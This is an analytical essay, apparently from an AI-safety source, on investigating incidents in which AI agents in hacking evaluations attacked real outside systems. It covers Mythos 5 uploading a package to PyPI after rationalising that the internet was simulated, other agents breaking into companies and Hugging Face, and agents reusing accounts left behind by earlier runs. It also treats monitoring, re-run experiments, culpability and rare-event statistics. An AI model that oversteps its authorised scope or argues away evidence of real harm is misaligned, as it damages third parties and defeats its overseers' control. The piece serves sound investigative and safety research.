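Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. The fresh instances didn't have the session's history, including a prompt that said there was no internet access, and good reason to expect a simulation should change how an agent reads a doubtful clue. But that expectation should weaken as contrary clues accumulate. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each clue is three times as likely to appear on a real system as on a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a simulation after *n*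 independent clues are 99 to 3ⁿ. They are 99 to 81 after four clues and 99 to 243 after five, which puts the probability of the real internet at about 71%. These numbers are invented, but Mythos 5 saw far more than five clues.

An agent can avoid this conclusion by imagining a simulation that produces every clue the real internet would, so that no clue is evidence for either one. Mythos 5 did something like this when it took each real domain it found as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. But such a replica is very unlikely, and it becomes less likely with each outside company it would have to include.

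The internal research model reached a similar conclusion by misreading the results of its tests, whereas Mythos 5 hardly tested anything. After its target disappeared, the internal model used roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. The model labelled 31% of its evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no view on the rest. A separate instance that saw the same items out of context labelled 66% as real. Comparing the 31% with Mythos 5's 1% slightly favours the internal model, because the 31% covers only the stretch in which it was actively considering the question.

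The main weakness of this method is that models leave things out of their written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If a transcript contains no mention of harm, the model may not have considered it, or may have considered it without writing it down.

Sometimes the reasoning is much plainer. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway.

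A model's reasons for not attacking are also informative. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, Opus 5 and several other models gave up mostly because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 gave up, it was mainly because of practical obstacles. This suggests that concern for its targets rarely stopped it, though it doesn't show what it believed about them.

### Interrupting with questions

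For the second method, researchers cut the transcript at some point, insert a question from a human, and sample the model's answers. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 session, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure stayed around 60% until about action 170 and had dropped to about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero when the model published the package.

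The agent may have talked itself out of a doubt, as its answers suggest, but the question can itself create the awareness it is supposed to detect. Recklessness requires *conscious* disregard of a risk, and the answers only show how the model responds once somebody has raised the subject. A driver who would agree, if asked, that his tyres are bald may not be thinking about them on the motorway.

The answers also vary a lot with the circumstances. In a separate experiment, researchers re-ran the session from two points just before the commitment and then asked about real-world impact. With no added evidence, only 10% of answers acknowledged any, compared with a peak of 88% slightly later in the session. The two results don't contradict each other, because the timing differed and the model had taken several new turns before it answered. But they make it hard to say what the model "thought"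 around then.

When the researchers described their question as a private note that no operator would read, the rate of acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27%. The model may suppress its concerns when it expects people to read them, or an invitation to confide may prompt confessions even when there is nothing to confess. The rate was slightly lower just after dangerous actions (13%) than after harmless ones (17%), but the difference is too small to rely on.

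When the model conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% probability that its target was real, and when challenged called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Nothing else had happened between the two answers. Anthropic reasons that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of a belief. That is right, but the model may have had no settled belief and produced whichever number suited the question.

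Even a 5% chance of planting malware on a registry that much of the world uses is a serious risk to take for an exercise. If the answer was sincere, the model was being reckless. In its favour, its next step was only to register an account, and it promised to abort if it met a genuine-looking identity check.

Opus 4.7's answers are more consistent. It said that the company was real 89% of the time, and it never answered "no" to that question or to the one about authorisation. But its answers also depend on the wording of the question. One answer put the probability of authorisation at 95%, yet when asked what the system *was*, the model gave an unrelated company an average probability of 25%. An investigator could quote the 95% to show good faith, or the 25% to show that the model knew it was taking a risk.

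The UK team had the same difficulty. Six of the seven models they compared often kept attacking in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

A model's concessions don't prove much when the question is leading. Researchers told the internal model that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether this was biased. Every answer conceded at least part of the point, 60% conceded all of it, and in 28% the model also changed its conclusion. Mythos 5's denials are more interesting. When asked about bias just after it decided to upload, it admitted any in only about 23% of answers, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a later version, nearly always admitted it when they read the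 same transcript.

### Re-running with the evidence changed

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. An incident report should arguably give more weight to re-runs, which measure what the model does. The other two methods are reliable only if the model can identify its reasons for acting and discloses them.

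In the main experiment on Mythos 5, researchers went back to two points, one when the model was only exploring and the other when it was about to commit to the upload (action 67). They edited the material the model could see to make the internet look more real or more simulated, then let it take five turns. At action 67, adding signs of reality raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% whether the edits suggested a real or a simulated internet. At the earlier point, that rate varied between 74% and 89%, and the edits had no clear effect.

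The 88% includes hedged remarks, such as that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation. When researchers asked afterwards about effects on real people or systems, 17% of answers across both starting points acknowledged any, compared with 10% for the unedited transcript and 3% with signs of a simulation. The error bars on the first two figures overlap. The edits certainly changed what the model wrote about its surroundings, but they may have changed its view of the danger much less, so these results don't establish that the model knew and didn't care.

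Mythos 5's behaviour did change when researchers made a blunter edit, adding one line to a tool's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Mythos 5 therefore wasn't indifferent to whether its target was real, but it behaved like an agent that stops only when harm is certain. In Anthropic's later simulated exercises, Mythos 5 stated a belief that something was fake in every run where it did something severely harmful. In 76% of those runs it said the whole environment was fake, and in the rest it said the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors.

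The UK results are harder to reconcile with this. When a model's context fills up, it writes a summary of its progress. Järviniemi and colleagues inserted up to 16 statements into this summary indicating, implicitly or explicitly, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually described attacking as harmful and out of scope when asked. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Attacks fell to three of 25 runs only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

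Where the information appeared probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic's decisive line was in the latest output, just before the model's next move. The UK edits were in a summary of past work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to drift away from them. If so, the model differs from a person, who wouldn't need to be reminded every few minutes that a target is real.

For Opus 4.7, the split between reading and more intrusive actions adds something to the totals of 69%, 67%, 23% and zero.

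| Change to the transcript | Reading only | Altering data, getting round a login or scanning | All action against the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner saying access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are evidence against two other explanations of the attack. If the model had secretly thought the company was fictional, proof that the business was long established should have deterred it. If it had not cared about permission, the banner should have made no difference. The remaining explanation is that the model mistakenly believed it had permission, which also fits the answers it gave when asked.

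The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per condition. If so, 69% and 67% differ by a single run, and the experiment could have missed an effect of about 15 points in either direction. The banner's effect is far too large to be due to chance. However, the model may merely obey whatever it last read about access. The banner is some evidence against this, because it came from the target and not the operator, and a target in a hacking exercise could easily display such a banner as part of the exercise. A better control would be an equally stern notice about something other than permission.

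Re-runs of the internal model show how much its misreading depended on having no way to quit the task. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it read the evidence correctly and never attacked the targets in front of it, but it then always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. In another version, they told it that it could use a command to end the task without penalty if it justified its belief that a fault had made the task impossible. It always quit within four turns when re-run from the point where it found its target dead, and it quit within ten turns 40% of the time when re-run from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real.

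An agent bent on breaking into strangers' machines wouldn't take the first exit. The model seems to have wanted a legitimate end to its task and, having none, found reasons to believe in an illegitimate one. (The offer is also a strong hint that quitting is acceptable, so it would be useful to know how often the model takes it while its target still works.)

All these experiments share some limits. Language models graded most of the results, and people checked only some of the grades. Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both. The re-runs also share one context. A hundred samples from action 67 all continue the same session, including whatever the model had already done wrong, so they are weak evidence about a session that began differently. Finally, the re-runs are simulations, so a model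 that says so is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their incident experiments because it noticed too often that it was in a simulation.

### Looking inside the model

The fourth method, examining the model's internal activity, could in principle settle questions that the others can't. If a model writes that it is in a simulation while internally representing the opposite, what it wrote doesn't excuse its actions. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which produces a paragraph describing the model's internal activity at a given point, and the template lens, which measures how closely that activity resembles the average activity just before a particular word.

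The template lens and the autoencoder both gave faint signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements that the environment was simulated. Where the model wrote such statements, the template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions included a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested that it was.

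However, the autoencoder can confabulate, fluently describing something that isn't there. The 19% would be easier to interpret next to the rate for sessions that truly were simulated, where every such signal would be a false alarm. The descriptions also repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing", in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But the model was writing a justification for continuing, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text.

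For the internal model, Anthropic looked at 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't proceed against a real target and then proceeded anyway, usually after arguing that this one was simulated. Ten of them, about 5%, contained a stable signal of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped contained none. This difference may be weak evidence because the signal is so rare. If the comparison group was the 15 remaining answers to that question, a 5% rate would produce no cases about half the time by chance.

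A report should not conclude from signals this faint that the agent knew something. They are most useful as a reason to examine the behaviour more closely.

### Momentum as a rival explanation

Belief may not be needed to explain the models' actions if they simply continue whatever they have been doing. A language model predicts text from the text before it, so 60 actions spent preparing an upload are a strong cue for a 61st. The best evidence for this is how quickly the reminder about scope lost its effect on Mythos 5. The share of re-runs that stopped fell from 90% to 55% after a single turn, and later to 40%. Without any reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model transcripts.

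Momentum would also explain much of the one-sided reading of evidence, because a model that is going to continue regardless will tend to write reasons for continuing. Anthropic suspects that something like this contributed to the biased reasoning, in which case momentum and bias aren't really competing explanations.

A similar objection applies to the UK report's argument for "motivated reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The team takes this pattern as a sign that the wish to finish the task was steering the reasoning. But the maintainer was real, so invalid arguments were always likely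 to favour the conclusion that it was simulated. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, and a lack of ability can't explain that.

Momentum alone doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 ignored proof that a company was real but responded to a banner about access, when both were a few lines of text inserted into the same session. It also doesn't explain why other models behaved differently at the same point. When researchers gave Mythos 5's transcript to other Claude models at action 67, most declined to take the next step in between half and two-thirds of runs, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined every time. Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. The momentum in the text was the same for all of them, except that Mythos 5 had written the text itself. The results from the internal model's transcript are less clear,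 because Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 almost always went ahead there too.

People have momentum too. Accident investigators use the term "plan continuation bias" when a pilot presses on with a landing after the weather has turned. They use it to explain how a competent pilot missed the signs, but the pilot's beliefs still matter. In a model, momentum makes it less likely that a harmful act expressed a considered decision, so it weakens any finding of purpose or knowledge about the harm, but not a finding of negligence.

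### Grading the four cases

The table applies the *Model Penal Code*'s grades of culpability to what each model did in the original incident, assuming a model can have the mental states those grades describe. The re-runs serve only as evidence about that incident.

| Model | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | To publish the package; not to harm outsiders | Not shown | Probable when it chose the plan | Yes |
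| Opus 4.7 | To enter the system and read its data | That the company was real; not that permission was lacking | Arguable | Yes |
| Internal research model | To enter a machine it took for another competitor's target | Not shown | Weak case | Yes |
| Early Opus 4.6 | To enter the third party's machine | Not shown | Possible | Probable |

The case for calling Mythos 5 reckless can be made from what it wrote and did during the run, without the follow-up questions or the interpretability tools. Around action 82, just after calling a real upload an attack, it wrote, unprompted, that it was "fairly confident" it was in a simulation. That wording implies it was aware it could be wrong. It went ahead even though it had named the harm and had easy ways to check.

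When the model published the package about 1,300 actions later, there was little sign that it still had any doubt, so its fault at that moment, taken alone, looks more like negligence. Whether the earlier recklessness carries over is partly a matter of policy. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who fails to notice a risk because he chose to get drunk still counts as reckless if he would have noticed it sober. Self-persuasion seems a fair parallel, since the model's own reasoning removed the doubt. A cautious report would give both grades and say which moment each applies to.

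The judgement about Opus 4.7 depends on what it believed about permission. It meant to get into the system and knew the company was real, so it can't be excused on the ground that it thought it was all a game. But it said almost nothing about authorisation, which fits an agent that carelessly assumed it had permission. The argument for recklessness is that, when asked, it gave a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. The model was reckless if awareness that appears only under questioning counts as conscious. It probably shouldn't count, because the researchers' question listed the possibility for it.

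The internal model has the best excuse. It investigated, reached a wrong conclusion from mixed evidence, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. It backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point, so the stop was partly luck. That low rate is evidence about the model's propensity, but it doesn't make the original conduct more culpable. The model was still negligent to trust a theory that could only be true if someone had copied the entire internet.

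Judging negligence requires a standard, and Ashton asks whether it should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. A partial, practical answer is to compare the agent's decision with those other models make from the same transcript. By that measure, Mythos 5 did much worse than its peers both at action 67 and in the UK incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in the UK incident, it began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Opus 4.7 was only slightly worse than most. The measure is rough because the September comparison sampled a single turn and each substitute had to continue another model's work. It could also set the standard too low, since a whole generation of models may share the same fault.

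The early Opus 4.6 is the hardest to grade. Its repeated attempts to quit are good evidence that it didn't aim to attack outsiders, but not evidence about what it noticed. Anthropic found that none of its reasoning described the environment as simulated and 87% treated its targets as part of the exercise. But at action 904 it wrote that the machines it had found were likely *not* part of its challenge and could be random cloud servers. If the machine it went on to enter was one of these, the model had acknowledged the risk more plainly than Opus 4.7 did anywhere in its reasoning. Anthropic hasn't re-run this session. Doing so from action 904, with a working quit command, would show whether the model went on because it had forgotten its doubt or because it couldn't leave.

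## Estimating how often the outcome would recur

A judgement that Mythos 5 was probably reckless in one session isn't enough for another company to estimate how likely it is to see the same behaviour. To estimate that, an investigator can set aside what the model believed and treat the harm as an event, much as an insurer treats a house fire. The investigator has to define the event precisely enough that two people would count it the same way, and then count the exposure, meaning the runs, hours or actions in which the event could have happened. Dividing the number of events by the exposure gives a rate, which needs to be reported with an interval and the conditions it applies to.

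### Rates, intervals and zeros

The usual model for counting runs is the binomial. It assumes *n* runs that each have the same probability *p* of producing the event, with no run affecting another. The probability of exactly *k* events is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, a model with a 10% chance of breaking out of its test environment on each run would still complete 20 runs without breaking out about 12% of the time.

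An investigator has the reverse problem, because they know the count and want *p*. A 95% interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. One good method for small counts is Wilson's, which gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share *k*/*n* and *z* is 1.96.

The Poisson model suits events that can happen several times in one run, and cases where exposure is measured in hours or actions. If μ is the rate multiplied by the exposure, the probability of *k* events is e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!. The Poisson model also closely approximates the binomial when events are rare and there are many runs.

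If an event never happened in *n* runs, its rate could still be well above zero. A reasonable upper limit is the rate *p* at which *n* runs would produce no events 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked. A variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The interval for that rate is roughly 26% to 52%, which is what 50 runs would give. If the ordinary models also had 50 runs each, the rule of three puts the upper limit on each one's attack rate at about 6%. That is well below the cheating variant's rate, but a 6% chance of attacking another company would still be alarming.

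### Six runs in 141,006

In July, Anthropic reported break-ins in six of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That is 4.3 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 9.3 under the Poisson model.

This interval is too narrow, because four of the six were the Opus 4.7 runs, which all came from one exercise and hit one company. Counting them as one event leaves three in 141,006, or 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2. That probably overcorrects, since each of the four runs could have turned out differently. Knowing how many times Opus 4.7 attempted that exercise would help more. Four attacks in four attempts would suggest that the model nearly always does this when it can, and four in 400 that it rarely does.

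The count also left out the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later. The total is now seven runs, but dividing seven by 141,006 would give the wrong rate, because 141,006 excludes the transcripts that the first search missed.

After finding that incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate is lower because the larger denominator mostly adds runs in which such a break-in could hardly have happened, not because the models had become safer. Those runs shouldn't count as exposure. Even the July total of 141,006 runs is probably too high, since the break-ins needed an open connection and usually a model that couldn't reach its flag by the intended route.

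The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, which is somewhat reassuring. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first stage had selected for signs of internet access. But another Claude-based monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated, so this review could have missed similar incidents. If a search finds only half of the true cases, the real rate is twice the observed one. Investigators can estimate the share a search finds by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

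### Ten runs in 122

The figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have a much smaller and clearer denominator. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published after its July 2026 tests, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2% with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

The 122 runs covered seven models, and the overall rate doesn't describe any of them well, because all but one of the affected runs were by Mythos 5. The other was by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

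| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five together | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to about 7% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the overall rate would have gone up even if every model behaved the same. A report should therefore give the rate for each model.

The estimate also depends on what counts as an event. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, but says that these were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Consistent with this, Mythos 5's 17 actions occurred in only nine of its 43 runs. If they had fallen at random, as the Poisson model assumes, about 14 runs would have had at least one. An agent that has taken one unsanctioned action is evidently more likely to take another, so a rate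 per action would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The binomial model assumes the runs are independent, so the true interval is probably wider than the formula gives. Conditions also varied, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

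A careful entry for Mythos 5 might read: *At least one unsanctioned action on the live internet in 9 of 43 runs (21%; 95% interval 11% to 35%, probably too narrow). Internet access on, developer's cyber safeguards off, some prompts faulty. Later runs could reuse accounts left by earlier ones.*

### How 0.004% and 82% can both be right

Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs per model, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time (confidence interval about 75% to 87%), Opus 5 31% (24% to 39%) and Mythos 5.1 33% (26% to 41%). Mythos 5 did so clearly more often than the other two, whose rates are too close to distinguish with this many runs.

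Anthropic presents the two newer models as an improvement, which they are compared with Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22% on the same test. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier on this measure rather than the peak of a trend that later reversed.

A reader who has seen 0.004% in one report and 82% in another may suspect that one of them is wrong. They are rates for different reference classes, meaning the sets of cases to which someone assigns a case when estimating its probability. The 0.004% covers every evaluation run in which Claude might have reached the internet, most of which presumably gave the model no reason to go looking for a stranger's system. The 82% covers only runs that put the model in a position where it had to give up or break the rules. The two are related by

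P(harm) = P(harm, given the position) × P(the position)

A model with an 82% rate would cause six incidents in 141,006 runs if it were in that position in about seven of them. This is only an illustration, because the runs came from several models and Mythos 5 was responsible for just one of the six break-ins.

The two rates also count different events, and the 82% is probably too high even for its own class, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic expects a fixed environment would have produced less of it. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use, so nobody can convert the 82% into a rate for customers.

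The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible, but a class can always be narrowed until it contains only the case itself, and the statistics become unreliable well before then. Which class to use depends on the decision. A laboratory estimating how many incidents to expect among next month's evaluations needs a broad class like the first. A company about to give Mythos 5 a task that may be impossible, with internet access, should give much more weight to the 82%. Quoting only the lower figure would mislead that company, even though the figure is accurate.

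### Whether each decision is a fresh one

A rate per run also leaves out what happens as a run gets longer. For example, the internal research model's 5.5% stopping rate covers only the first ten actions of each re-run. The re-runs began at action 1,238, where the agent in the original run recognised a real company's name. Anthropic notes that the 5.5% rate could mean two quite different things for a longer run.

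If each window of ten actions has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the model, the chance that it has stopped within *n* windows is 1 − 0.945ⁿ, which reaches 49% after 12 windows, or 120 actions. The model would be slow to stop, taking about 18 windows on average, but it would nearly always stop eventually.

If the decisions are perfectly correlated, a run either stops in the first window or never does, so 5.5% of runs stop and the rest continue until something else ends them. The correlation could also be partial. For example, half of the runs could have an 11% chance of stopping in each window and the other half no chance, which also gives 5.5% for the first window.

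| Assumption | Stopped within 1 window | Within 12 | Within 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent decisions | 5.5% | 49% | 90% |
| Half the runs never stop | 5.5% | 38% | 50% |
| Perfectly correlated decisions | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The first column is the same in every row, so we couldn't distinguish these cases with ten-action re-runs, however many we did. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The momentum effect suggests some correlation, because a model that has just argued for continuing despite a warning still has that argument in its context. Longer re-runs would help to distinguish the cases. If about 5.5% of the remaining runs stop in each window, the decisions are behaving as if they were independent, whereas a falling share would suggest that some runs have become unlikely to stop.

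The chance of stopping also depends on the evidence the model encounters. No re-run stopped when researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and every re-run stopped when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The 49% estimate therefore holds only if the model keeps encountering evidence about as strong as that name. Relying on it also means tolerating 120 more actions against somebody's system while waiting to see whether the model stops.

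### Systematic and inconsistent error

Rates don't distinguish a model that goes wrong in the same way each time from one whose failures have nothing in common. The split between bias and variance in *The Hot Mess of AI* was an attempt to measure this difference. Hägele and colleagues write a model's error on a question as squared bias plus variance, and define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance:

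error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

A score of 0 means the model's errors are the same on every attempt, and a score of 1 means they are entirely inconsistent. The score doesn't depend on how many errors the model makes, so a model can become both more accurate and more incoherent if training removes its systematic mistakes faster than its erratic ones.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent when reasoning was longer, but this might only reflect difficulty, since harder questions need more reasoning. They therefore also compared attempts at the *same* question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were markedly less consistent, although about as accurate.

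Within one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but no better or slightly worse on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

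Averaging several answers to the same question removed much of the inconsistency, with variance falling in proportion to the number of answers averaged. This rarely helps an agent, because actions such as deleting a stranger's account can't be repeated and averaged.

The critics mostly objected to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the forum user RobertM, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It would score as hugely incoherent, but RobertM saw no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that having such a model would still be a much better position to be in, because any unintended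 goal would vary from one instance to the next. He also defended the results on size, but accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy.

In another reply, in the comments under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the team conceded that the term "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team hadn't studied whether a model's errors *within* one transcript are consistent with each other. That matters for an incident like the PyPI upload, in which Mythos 5 spent most of 1,881 actions on a single plan. Its behavior within that run was thoroughly consistent, even if another run might have gone differently.

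*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the result on length might come from the questions and not the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. This is a fair objection to a claim about how models work, but it matters less to an investigator, who needs to know that long runs may be hard to reproduce, whatever the reason. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding on length but argues that the score combines failures with different causes and fixes.

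Error-incoherence has a further problem when the outcome is either harm or no harm, because it then depends only on how often harm occurs. If a harmful run counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, with 0 as the target, and the model causes harm in a share *p* of runs, then the average squared error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. It would be 0.18 for Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise and 0.69 for Opus 5. For harm in six of 141,006 runs, it would be 0.99996.

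This arithmetic makes any rare harm look like an accident. If a trigger appeared once in 20,000 runs, a model that always attacked in response to it would get almost the same score as one that attacked at random. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating bias and variance separately for each question. An investigator should likewise calculate them separately for each situation, because a model that always attacks in one situation has a systematic fault, even if that situation is rare.

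### Forecasting what tests haven't shown

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per run has about a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test runs. Over a million runs in ordinary use, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity once enough people use a model.

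Testers can get more out of a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the behaviour. A query that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will almost always pass a test that tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%. Most of the risk in a large deployment usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will be.

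The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and transforms each probability *p* into −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as floods, suggests that these scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the forecast extends that line to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 and then 1.8. A developer who had not observed any failures could therefore forecast that the worst query in 10,000 would succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about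 once in 60.

For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of this kind, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Their method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, though Jones and colleagues warn that such answers may not match behaviour in open-ended tasks.

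The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That assumption didn't hold in the Claude incidents. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Extrapolating from other exercises couldn't have accounted for that situation.

Other methods estimate the probability of one specific rare event. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then adjusts for the difference in how likely the real model is to produce them. If half of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful, and each of those is 10,000 times less likely to come from the real model, the estimate for the real model is 0.5/10,000, or one in 20,000. It is hard to build an unsafe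 version that fails in the same ways as the real one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's internal activity instead, and distinguishes such precise estimates from Jones and colleagues' forecasts of when failures will emerge at scale.

The newest approach may suit agents best. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but periodically shift effort towards partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. Methods of this type give each partial output a weight, so continuing the dangerous ones more often doesn't inflate the final estimate.

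Anthropic did not use such weights when it re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript from action 67. Mythos 5 went ahead with the next step in about 77% of the re-runs, which is the probability of going ahead *once a run has reached that point*. Nobody knows how many runs of the exercise would reach that point, so a report would be wrong to quote 77% as the chance of another PyPI upload.

### What a rate can prove about one case

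In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organiser sues one spectator and has no other evidence. A civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%. By that standard the organiser should win, and should also win against each of the other spectators, including the 499 who paid. Almost everybody finds this unacceptable, and raising the share of gatecrashers to 90% doesn't make it much more acceptable.

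In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a verdict needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the particular fact. A witness who saw the spectator climb the fence reports it because it happened, but the count of ticket stubs would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) put a similar idea in terms of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if a court relying on it would probably have reached a different finding had the facts been different. They think sensitivity matters to the law because of incentives. Someone whom a court will judge by the crowd's behaviour has less reason to buy a ticket.

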